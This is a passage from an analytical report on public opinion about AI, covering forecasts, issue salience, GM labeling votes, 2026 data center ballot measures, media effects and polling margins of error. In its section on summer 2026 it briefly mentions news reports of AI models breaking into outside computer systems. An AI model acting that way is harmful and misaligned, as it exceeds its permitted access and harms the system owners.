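The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a survey of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 6% in the first year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes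 problem, which is on the list.

Experts and superforecasters have raised their ratings of AI's likely impact more than the public has. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, using a ten-level scale on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, but the public's rose by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public also fell from second place to 22nd on ForecastBench, the institute's ranking of forecasters, in about a year as language models improved.

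The tournament gives no evidence that the public also underestimates the danger from AI. Among its participants, accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of extinction. The public's forecasts of slow AI progress do suggest that its extinction estimates are based on something other than a view of how fast AI will improve, perhaps the general unease that other polls find.

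### Using these polls as risk estimates

A government that took the graduates' numbers literally could justify almost any policy. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction from AI means 160 million expected deaths, which would justify spending enormous sums to reduce the risk even slightly. A chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. The estimates change too much with the design of the form to be usable in a cost-benefit analysis.

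Comparisons within a single survey are safer. If people rate pandemics, nuclear war and AI in the same format, the order of their answers is probably meaningful. A change over several years may be too, if the format stays fixed. Even then, pollsters should publish the whole distribution, including how many people answered 0, 1 and 50, and word the question in odds for a random half of the sample. If the two halves rank the risks differently, the ranking isn't reliable either.

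## From stated concern to priorities and votes

Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may never think about AI when choosing a senator. Most of the polls described so far measure prompted concern, which is the worry people express about a risk that the question names. Salience is how readily an issue comes to people's minds unprompted and how much it matters to them compared with other issues. A politician deciding whether to spend a year on an AI bill needs to know about both.

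### Labels on modified food

Many people can express a concern when asked about it that few would raise on their own. Hallman, Cuite and Morin (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Labeling Genetically Modified Foods*, surveyed Americans online in October 2013. Before mentioning genetic modification, they asked what information people would like to see on food labels that wasn't already there. Only 7% brought up genetically modified (GM) food, according to Rutgers University's *Most Americans Pay Little Attention to Genetically Modified Foods, Survey Says*. When the researchers asked directly whether GM food should have to be labeled, 73% said yes. In another survey that year, only 3% mentioned it unprompted, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *IFIC Food & Health survey 2013* (2013).

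Hallman's team also had people rate the importance of different kinds of label information. Fifty-nine percent called information about GM ingredients very or extremely important, which sounds like a priority. But 63% gave the same rating to hormones, 62% to pesticides, 61% to antibiotics, 60% to whether the food came from the United States, and 59% to allergens. Respondents can call everything important on a rating scale, so it says little about what they would put first. (An allergen can kill someone within minutes.)

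People may also want GM food labeled without wanting to make decisions about it themselves. McFadden and Lusk found almost as much support for labeling food that contains DNA as for labeling GM food, and they found that most consumers would rather leave decisions about GM food to experts.

### Proposition 37

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many GM foods. A University of Southern California and Los Angeles Times poll in September had it ahead by 61% to 25%. By late October the same poll had it ahead by only 44% to 42%, and it lost with 48.6% of the vote. Rasmussen Reports' *73% Favor Labels for Genetically Modified Food* describes a national poll from April 2013 in which support for labels was about the same as in May 2012. The fall in support for the proposition therefore probably had more to do with the campaign in California than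 with a general change of mind about labels.

The campaign against the measure, funded mostly by seed and food companies, spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as the measure's supporters. Opponents said in advertisements that labeling would add up to $400 a year to a family's grocery bill, a cost that a simple poll question about labels leaves out, and they attacked exemptions such as the one for restaurant meals. People who are unsure about a complicated measure may also vote no because that keeps the law as it is. If the October poll was exactly right, about two-thirds of the 14% who hadn't taken a side must have voted no, though an error of a few points in the poll would change that figure a lot.

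All of this happened in a single campaign, so we can't tell from the result how much each cause mattered. Low salience probably made the advertisements more effective. In Zaller and Feldman's model, someone who rarely thinks about an issue can base their answer on a single consideration, such as the grocery bill.

### Ways to measure salience

The classic measure of priorities is an open question such as "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" It doesn't remind anyone of a particular issue. But each person usually gives one answer, so if gasoline prices doubled, AI's share of the answers would probably fall even if nobody worried less about AI. Researchers also have to sort the answers into categories, and they may count "my electric bill" as a cost-of-living concern even if the respondent blames a data center for it.

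Many pollsters offer a list instead. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose artificial intelligence as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% chose it as the second biggest. For the cost of living, the figures were 29% and 17%. Few voters picked AI, even though the list showed it to people who might not have thought of it themselves. However, someone who fears losing a job to AI could reasonably have chosen "jobs and the economy".

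In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities used a forced-choice question that asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from several options. Forty-two percent chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid impact. Many of the other 96% may still have thought AI dangerous, since forced-choice questions rank people's concerns but don't measure how strong they are.

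None of these measures shows directly whether an issue changes votes. Political scientists often model a voter's choice between candidates A and B as a weighted sum over the issues:

A's advantage = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

For each issue, d is how much closer candidate A is than candidate B to the voter's view, and w is how much weight the voter gives that issue. Suppose a woman wants strict rules on AI and prefers A on that issue (d = 2), but prefers B on the cost of living (d = −1). If her weights are 1 for AI and 5 for the cost of living, A's advantage is (1 × 2) + (5 × −1) = −3, and she votes for B. Researchers can estimate such weights with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented candidates whose positions vary at random. The more often a candidate's position on an issue changes people's choices, the more weight that issue has.

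Even an issue that voters give a lot of weight has no effect on their votes if the candidates don't differ on it. This may be common with AI. According to Fortune, the September 2026 AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI.

In a referendum, the weight voters give each issue hardly matters. The woman in the example votes for strict AI rules if they are on the ballot by themselves, because she doesn't have to give up anything on the cost of living. A measure can therefore win a referendum easily even if the issue it addresses ranks near the bottom of every list of priorities.

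### AI as a voting issue

The 2023 Rethink Priorities poll estimated that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Yet 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, and 51% supported a pause on some AI research. Since 72% and 70% add up to 142%, at least 42% of adults must have worried little and still wanted regulation. People can support regulating a risk they rarely worry about, just as most people who favor restaurant inspections don't worry about salmonella every day. Rethink Priorities noted that it had no figures for worry about other issues, so AI may not have been unusual.

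By the midterm elections of November 2026, data centers had become a campaign issue across the country, and pollsters tried to measure how much they mattered. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares exit polls by NBC News and the Associated Press (AP) with an OpenAI-funded survey by TrueDot.ai. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites an earlier NBC poll, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports on a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm.

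| Poll | What voters were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to their vote for Congress | 56% a crucial or major factor |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and then how much | 33% influenced |
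| AP Voter Poll | How much AI data centers mattered to their vote | About 25% crucial |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| TrueDot.ai, whole sample | The most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

The results run from 57% to 1%, mostly because the questions measure different things. NBC's exit poll let voters call any number of issues a crucial or major factor. Ninety percent said this of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. Including the share for AI and data centers, the five add up to 382%, so the average voter rated almost four of the five issues as crucial or major. Single-choice questions can understate concern because they record only each voter's top issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll*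 (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left only about 30% for everything else.

TrueDot's split-ballot experiment is the best evidence that wording matters here. The two halves of the sample, about 976 people each, differed by 24 points, and the margin of error on that difference is 4.3 points. OpenAI's interest in a low figure doesn't explain why two random halves of the same sample gave such different answers. Asking "how much" assumes some influence, and people tend to go along with that. Asking "at all" first makes it easy to say no, perhaps too easy for someone who wants to finish the survey.

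The range also depends on whether a poll asks about AI or about data centers. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, and 15% named harms from AI. The 56% in NBC's exit poll is therefore poor evidence that most voters had AI risk in mind.

It is even harder to tell whether the issue changed who won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), the advocacy group Climate Power cites an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. But voters who prefer a party on data centers may still choose it for other reasons, and Republicans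 were unpopular on many issues that year.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters" on its own scorecard. That count means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. Reason, which argues that data centers did matter, acknowledges that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which would have left voters little choice on the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers clearer evidence that the issue had limited influence on votes. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

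### Polls and ballots on data centers

The same election gave pollsters an unusual chance to compare stated opposition with votes. Lundry, who built a tracker for local measures on data centers, counted 47 in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, which Mills cites, counted 41 contests and also found that this side lost only one.

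Earlier polls had pointed to a result like this. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reports that in August, 67% of Wisconsin's registered voters supported a one-year construction ban. Ohio had 21 of the 47 measures, and an October poll cited in Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

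The match is less exact than it looks, because the polls covered whole states or the whole country, while the votes were held in individual towns and counties. Some of these places voted because local opponents had organized. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to force a vote on four rezonings, and about 80% voted to overturn them. If the places that voted were more hostile to data centers than the rest of their states, they should have shown more opposition than the statewide polls did, so the close match could mean that the polls overstated opposition a little. The polls still matched the votes on which side won and, roughly, on the size of the majority.

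Poll results still varied after the election. NBC's and CBS's exit polls both found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, while Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition 19 points lower in the same month. Opposition also depends on how close the data center would be. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town, so a national question would have been a poor guide to a local vote.

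Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased their construction. Opponents of data centers won both kinds of vote, so neither a habit of agreeing nor a habit of voting no can explain the results.

The text on the ballot seemed to matter. The side favoring restrictions averaged 76% in the 38 measures that mentioned data centers by name and 64% in the nine that didn't. It averaged 51% in the five measures that concerned only procedures, such as public votes on big developments. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted and about three in four rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Different towns voted on different measures, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But many proposals for regulating AI are also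 procedures, such as safety reviews, and they might do worse on a ballot than general opposition to AI would suggest.

Cost is a likely reason that data center opponents kept their majority while supporters of GM labels lost theirs. Opponents of Proposition 37 told voters that it would raise their grocery bills, whereas many voters in 2026 thought that restricting data centers would protect them from higher electricity bills. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bills. Voters had also heard months of local arguments about data centers, so advertisements may have been less likely to raise new doubts.

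Money could be another reason, though it doesn't guarantee success. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that well-funded groups supporting faster AI development struggled to win. One of them, Leading the Future, had announced about $100 million in backing, but it supported candidates rather than ballot measures. A company fighting dozens of small local measures also can't concentrate its advertising the way the food industry could in California.

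### Why AI had not polarized voters

Before 2026, political parties in the United States and Europe had mostly ignored AI. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a survey experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The results therefore describe opinion well before the fight over data centers.

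In a randomly chosen control group that read no political message about AI, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions. At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link to the petition they had chosen. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample did.

That comparison is a little unfair to the respondents. The polling company didn't allow the link to appear right after the question about signing, so people had to stay interested until the end of the survey, go to another website and sign a public petition. A petition signed by three percent of a country's adults would also be very large. Still, the gap shows that people who say they are willing to act will often make little effort to do so.

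The other respondents each read one of three invented political statements. A pessimistic one, which warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 points. A balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced and optimistic statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a campaign against AI, had no significant effect on willingness to sign, so the paper's conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization is too broad.

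Battiston and colleagues argue that parties had little to gain from AI because political messages drew people toward the middle. The optimistic statement mainly affected pessimists, and the warnings about jobs mainly affected optimists. Among those who actually signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Uncertainty about who would win or lose from AI gave parties another reason to wait. The effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, so the effect of one statement is weak evidence of what a long campaign might do.

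Since then, American politicians have begun campaigning on an AI-related issue, data centers, but it fits the paper's account better than one might expect. In CBS's exit poll, majorities of Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%) opposed a local data center.

### Which messages move people

Some campaigners have tested ways to make AI rank higher among voters' priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed messages about AI to 1,063 Americans from online panels in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

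The study used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Over 15 questions, a respondent saw each message about three times on average. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least, and scores near zero if they pick it about equally often as each. Forcing a choice avoids the problem in Hallman's survey, where people could call everything important.

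Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. The paper's summary says existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can pull down the average. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist did poorly and the other two scored about zero.

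The test measured which messages people found compelling, not what they did afterward. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs might therefore be a weaker theme for a petition than the scores suggest. The method also only compares messages with each other, so warnings about extinction could still affect some people even though they ranked last.

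Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilize the public in favor of rules to reduce AI risks. They consider extinction one of those risks and were not trying to show that people are right to ignore it, but they argue that campaigners will get further by talking about jobs and children. Because the test supports the strategy they recommend, it would be useful for researchers who are not planning a campaign to repeat it, especially after a year in which AI risk received much more attention.

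### Low-priority opinions can still be real

Just before the midterms, some commentators argued that voters didn't care much about data centers because only 3% had named them as the top issue in NBC's October poll. Reason replied that almost nobody would have named them in 2024, and that anger about electricity prices was part of the anger about the cost of living, which came first in the same poll. The local votes are stronger evidence against the commentators' argument, because they show that people who rank an issue low can still hold a firm enough opinion on it to vote three to one when asked directly.

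Cygnal's post-election poll suggests that the same may be true of AI companies. Only 1% of respondents said AI drove their vote. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Because the question was prompted, the answers are weaker evidence than votes would be.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. A legislator could ignore a sincere majority in favor of AI safety standards for years at little electoral risk, until an accident or a run of alarming news made AI a higher priority for voters.

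## How news coverage moves survey results

News coverage can change survey answers in three ways. It can put a subject on people's minds, so that more of them name it when a pollster asks about the country's problems. It can supply the considerations people draw on when they answer. People can also learn facts from it, such as that a product exists.

If coverage only puts AI on people's minds, AI should rise in lists of top concerns while the balance between people who welcome it and people who fear it stays the same. Coverage that gives people new reasons to welcome or fear AI should shift that balance, but if Zaller and Feldman's model is right, the shift should shrink once the stories stop. Gains in knowledge should last longest, since few people who learn that ChatGPT exists will forget it. A single story can have all three effects at once, so polls rarely show these patterns separately.

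### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on the environment by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public attention to a problem rises and falls. At first only experts and campaigners worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They gradually realize what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue replaces it. Finally the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals, although the agencies and programs set up when attention was at its peak usually survive.

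Downs thought this cycle most likely when the problem hurts only a minority of people, isn't exciting enough to hold an audience, and can't be solved without threatening benefits that a majority or a powerful minority enjoys. He didn't say how long any stage lasts, which makes the theory hard to disprove. The theory also describes attention rather than opinion, and someone can stop thinking about nuclear power but still oppose it.

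### Nuclear power before and after accidents

Nuclear power is a good test because pollsters have asked about it for half a century and the accidents have exact dates. In 1977, 69% of Americans told CBS News that they approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, days after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 46% did. Some of that drop may have come before the accident, since the polls were almost two years apart.

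Support did not fully recover when the accident left the front pages. The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of polls in 1994 and found a partial rebound within months, followed by growing opposition in the 1980s. CBS's figure was 34% in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine. By 2008 it had risen to 57%, still 12 points below the 1977 level.

The American reaction to Fukushima was much shorter. In March 2011, after a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Japanese plant, CBS found 43% in favor of new nuclear plants, down 14 points from 2008. But Gallup found no lasting change. Each March it asks whether people favor nuclear energy as a source of electricity, and 57% did in a poll finished days before the accident and again a year later. The two pollsters asked different questions, and CBS's previous reading was almost three years old. Still, the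 most likely explanation is that support dropped and recovered within a year, between two of Gallup's polls.

Gallup's figure fell to 44% in 2016, when energy was cheap and there was no major nuclear accident, and rose to 61% in 2025. Slow changes in circumstances can therefore shift opinion roughly as much as a disaster does.

In Japan the shift lasted more than a decade. It was not until February 2023 that a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found more people in favor of restarting reactors (51%) than against it (42%). The shift probably lasted longer in Japan than in the United States because the Japanese had constant reminders, including evacuated towns and idle reactors, while Americans mainly had a few weeks of television coverage. A comparison of two countries can't prove this, however.

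Downs's theory fits the American response to Fukushima fairly well. After Three Mile Island, attention presumably faded as he would have expected, but opposition to nuclear power persisted. A policymaker reading the CBS polls of April 1979 and March 2011 would have seen a large drop in support both times and had little basis for telling which drop would last.

### How big a change has to be

Most changes in AI polls are far smaller than these. When two polls each interview 1,000 people and get results near 50%, the margin of error on the change between them is

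1.96 × √( 0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000 ) = 0.044

If the samples are simple random samples, a change of less than about 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. The threshold would be 5.7 points with the design effect of 1.67 in the Annenberg survey.

Polls can also miss a real change. If opinion shifts by exactly 4.4 points, chance is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so the polls will detect the shift only about half the time. The shift has to be about 6.3 points to have an 80% chance of detection. To have the same chance of detecting a two-point shift, each poll would need about 9,800 people.

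Interviewing the same people in both polls is a cheaper way to reduce the margin of error on the change. If their answers in the two polls have a correlation of r, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − r). The correlation for Annenberg's question on AI's impact was 0.64, which would reduce a margin of 4.4 points to 2.6.

The calculation also assumes that the reader picked the question in advance. Someone who compares 20 questions across two polls should expect one to cross the threshold by chance even if nobody changed their mind, and journalists are likely to put that one in the headline.

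### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew's excited-or-concerned question is the best-known American series on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) gives all six results.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
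| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the first two rows are not strictly comparable. The December 2022 survey and the one the following summer used the same wording. Between them, the concerned group grew by 14 points, while the "equally both" group shrank by 10 and the excited group by 5. Many of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before and came to give more weight to their worries, as one would expect if news coverage had given them new things to consider. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI also rose, but by less, from 26% to 33% (Pew Research Center, 2023).

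The jump, which people often credit to ChatGPT, probably came some time after OpenAI released the product on November 30, 2022. Pew's December survey began 12 days after the release and shows almost no change from 2021. Monmouth's January 2023 poll, as Dreksler and colleagues note, found views on AI's harm and good much as they had been in 2015. The months that followed also brought the open letter calling for a pause and many other public warnings, and Pew's series can't separate their effect from ChatGPT's.

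Answers to other questions shifted by different amounts over roughly the same period. Dreksler and colleagues found that the share of people in Britain expecting AI's impact on society to be negative rose by only 5 points between the summers of 2022 and 2023, to 25%. The share of British adults who said AI products made them nervous rose by 16 points between December 2021 and 2023, compared with 11 points in the United States. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents each, from early 2022 and the summer of 2023, and finds that acceptance of AI fell significantly in four of seven decision-making scenarios. Attitudes became more negative in all three countries, but no single figure describes how much concern grew.

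Since 2023 Pew's overall result has stayed between 50% and 52%, but answers to a more specific question have changed. The share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. If the earlier survey had about the same margin of error as the later one, 1.8 points, the margin on the change is 2.5 points, so the shift was almost certainly real. Although the overall result has been flat, Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults' concern is rising.

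### What coverage taught Germans and the Dutch

Annual polls are too far apart to show how opinion follows the news month by month. Germany's MeMo:KI project was better suited to this because it surveyed about 1,000 people each month and also analyzed media coverage. The project page, *MeMo:KI*, from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), describes German reporting on AI as strongly driven by particular events. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) explains that in the project's first year, the AI questions were part of a general survey, so people couldn't choose to take part because they were interested in AI.

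German news outlets published about 113 articles on AI a month in 2022, then 365 in January 2023 and 674 in May. These counts, from MeMo:KI's media analysis, appear in Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz*. The share of people who noticed AI coverage grew much less at first. Lamarr Institute's *(No) opinion on Artificial Intelligence?* reports that 30.8% of respondents noticed a media item about AI at least weekly in December 2022, and 35.5% in January. This 4.7-point rise only just exceeds the 4.1-point margin of error for the change.

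*3 Jahre ChatGPT*, from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, reports that the share of MeMo:KI respondents who knew of ChatGPT rose from a quarter at the start of 2023 to 46% by March. Up to early 2023, though, about 30% of respondents consistently rated their knowledge of AI as poor, and about half were ambivalent about its uses. People can learn a product's name from the news without feeling they understand the technology better.

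A Dutch study separates learning from changes in attitude more directly. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, followed a panel of respondents through 2023 and linked their answers to 2,056 articles about ChatGPT in the outlets they said they used. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the study's model predicts that 54% of those with high news exposure would have heard of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. (High and low here mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

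Exposure to negative coverage did not measurably change opinions. People whose usual outlets were more negative about ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to think it would make society worse, and panel members' views became slightly more positive over the year. The coverage also gave people little reason to become more alarmed, since its tone stayed about the same and the share of negative sentences fell.

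This is weaker evidence against media effects than it may seem. The exposure measure treats anyone who reads a newspaper as having seen its ChatGPT stories, and such a rough measure tends to hide real effects. The sample also shrank from 2,216 people to 1,128 by the last wave. The first questions about ChatGPT came in January and February 2023, so the study would have missed any change in the weeks just after the release.

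### The summer of 2026

Alarming news stories do not seem to move every opinion about AI. From July to September 2026, news outlets repeatedly reported AI models breaking into outside computer systems. The Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30 found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its March poll.

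If both polls had a margin of error of about 3.4 points, as Quinnipiac's did in May, the margin of error on the change between them would be 4.8 points. The news might therefore have moved opinion by three or four points without the polls clearly showing it.

But the question itself is probably the main reason. It asks about people's daily lives, which a break-in at a distant company changes little. Respondents may instead think of chatbots, homework or job applications. Even when Quinnipiac asked directly about autonomous AI agents, 33% said they were more concerned about agents harming humanity, while 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm. Without an earlier result to compare, nobody can tell whether the summer's news raised the 33% figure.

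In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between late winter and early summer 2026, while the share expecting AI to affect the country negatively hardly changed. Similarly, in Pew's surveys, expectations about jobs shifted but general concern didn't. Both results suggest that opinion changes most on concrete questions, where a new argument about electricity bills or layoffs bears directly on the answer.

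These comparisons can't show whether the break-in stories affected survey results, because Annenberg and Pew had finished interviewing before July. A proper test would need an identically worded question about AI systems acting on their own in both March and September. The questions on human extinction that YouGov asked in March and Quinnipiac asked in September are too different to compare.

### Experiments with news stories

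Researchers can avoid the problem of timing by randomly assigning what respondents read. In May 2024, American researchers gave one group of respondents a mock news article on AI's benefits and another group one on its risks, each about 400 words long. A control group read only a definition of AI. All three groups then rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life on scales from 1 to 7.

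The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40, and the article on risks lowered it by twice as much, 0.80, or about 13% of the scale's range. The articles had less effect on what people wanted from government. The risk article raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21, and the benefits article did not significantly change it.

Two features of the design may have inflated the effects. First, the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent under 30 seconds on the article, and the groups assigned an article ended up about a third smaller than the control group. If the groups began at the same size, the remaining readers were probably more attentive than average. Second, people answered immediately after reading, whereas in ordinary life they might skim a headline, see an opposing one, and talk to a pollster weeks later. In an earlier experiment that used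 only one-sentence messages, support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% with a positive one and 55% with a negative one.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing the common complaint that stories about human extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. The 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

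This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't stop people from worrying about another. It is weaker evidence about whether risks compete for priority, as they do when a legislature chooses which bill to take up first or a newspaper fills its limited front page. An experiment to test for that kind of distraction would have to make respondents rank the risks.

Surveys at a Harvard event in March 2026 measured how people reacted to a much longer message. Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, gave a short talk and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 attendees who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly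 severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median rose from the 40–60% answer to the 60–80% answer, although 61% of the attendees didn't change their answer. Respondents had only seven ranges to choose from, so a few people near the middle could push the median up a whole step and make the change look much bigger than it was.

Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. There was no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even when answering anonymously. The size of the shift is therefore weak evidence about the general public.

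Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups are tiny, but Zaller and Feldman's model would predict such increases among people with few other arguments to recall. After about an hour, the newcomers' confidence in their estimates had also risen the most.

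None of these results shows how long the effects of news coverage last. The effects in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had faded within about two months, but people see the same message repeatedly in real coverage, so its effects may last longer.

### Telling a spike from a lasting shift

Pollsters need at least three polls to identify a lasting shift: one before the news, one soon after and one well after it has died down. Suppose concern is 50% before an incident, 60% the week after and 54% six months later. Concern rose 10 points, and perhaps 4 of them lasted. With 1,000 people per poll, however, the margin of error for the difference between two polls is 4.4 points, so the 4-point rise could be due to chance. Averaging four monthly polls from before the incident and four from well after it would cut that margin to 2.2 points, small enough to detect a 4-point change.

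Many polls lack a baseline from before the event because pollsters ask about a subject once it is in the news. CBS polled on nuclear power within weeks of both Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Together, such polls overrepresent moments of alarm, so a reader who relies on them may conclude that the public is always frightened.

Regular measurement solves this. *Support for AI Development* (2024) argues for surveying continuously, so that comparable figures exist from before, during and after an incident. Its author had asked Americans one question about support for AI development every week from 2020 through 2022, and reports that the average answer never fell below the midpoint of the scale in 82 weeks of using the question.

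Germany has moved to larger, less frequent surveys. MeMo:KI's successor, described in Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence 3.0*, surveys about 1,600 people every six months. The larger sample reduces the margin of error on a change between surveys to about 3.5 points, but the surveys could miss a two-month spike, as Gallup's missed the American reaction to Fukushima.

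It also helps to ask about an unrelated technology for comparison. If concern about AI rises by 6 points after an AI incident and concern about gene editing rises by 5, the incident probably explains little of the rise in concern about AI. The public may have become more pessimistic in general, or the pollster may have reached a different mix of respondents.

American concern about AI rose in 2023, and Pew has recorded the higher level four times in three years. This looks like a lasting shift, but AI stayed in the news throughout that time. People may have settled on a more worried view, or new stories may keep renewing the worry before it fades. Pew could tell which only if coverage of AI fell sharply and stayed low for a year or two.

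## What the public and experts predicted about election deepfakes

In June 2018, researchers who study AI and its effects on society bet cocktails on whether a political deepfake would go viral that year. The "yes" side would win if, by the end of the year, a deepfake of a political candidate got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, according to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), a story from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

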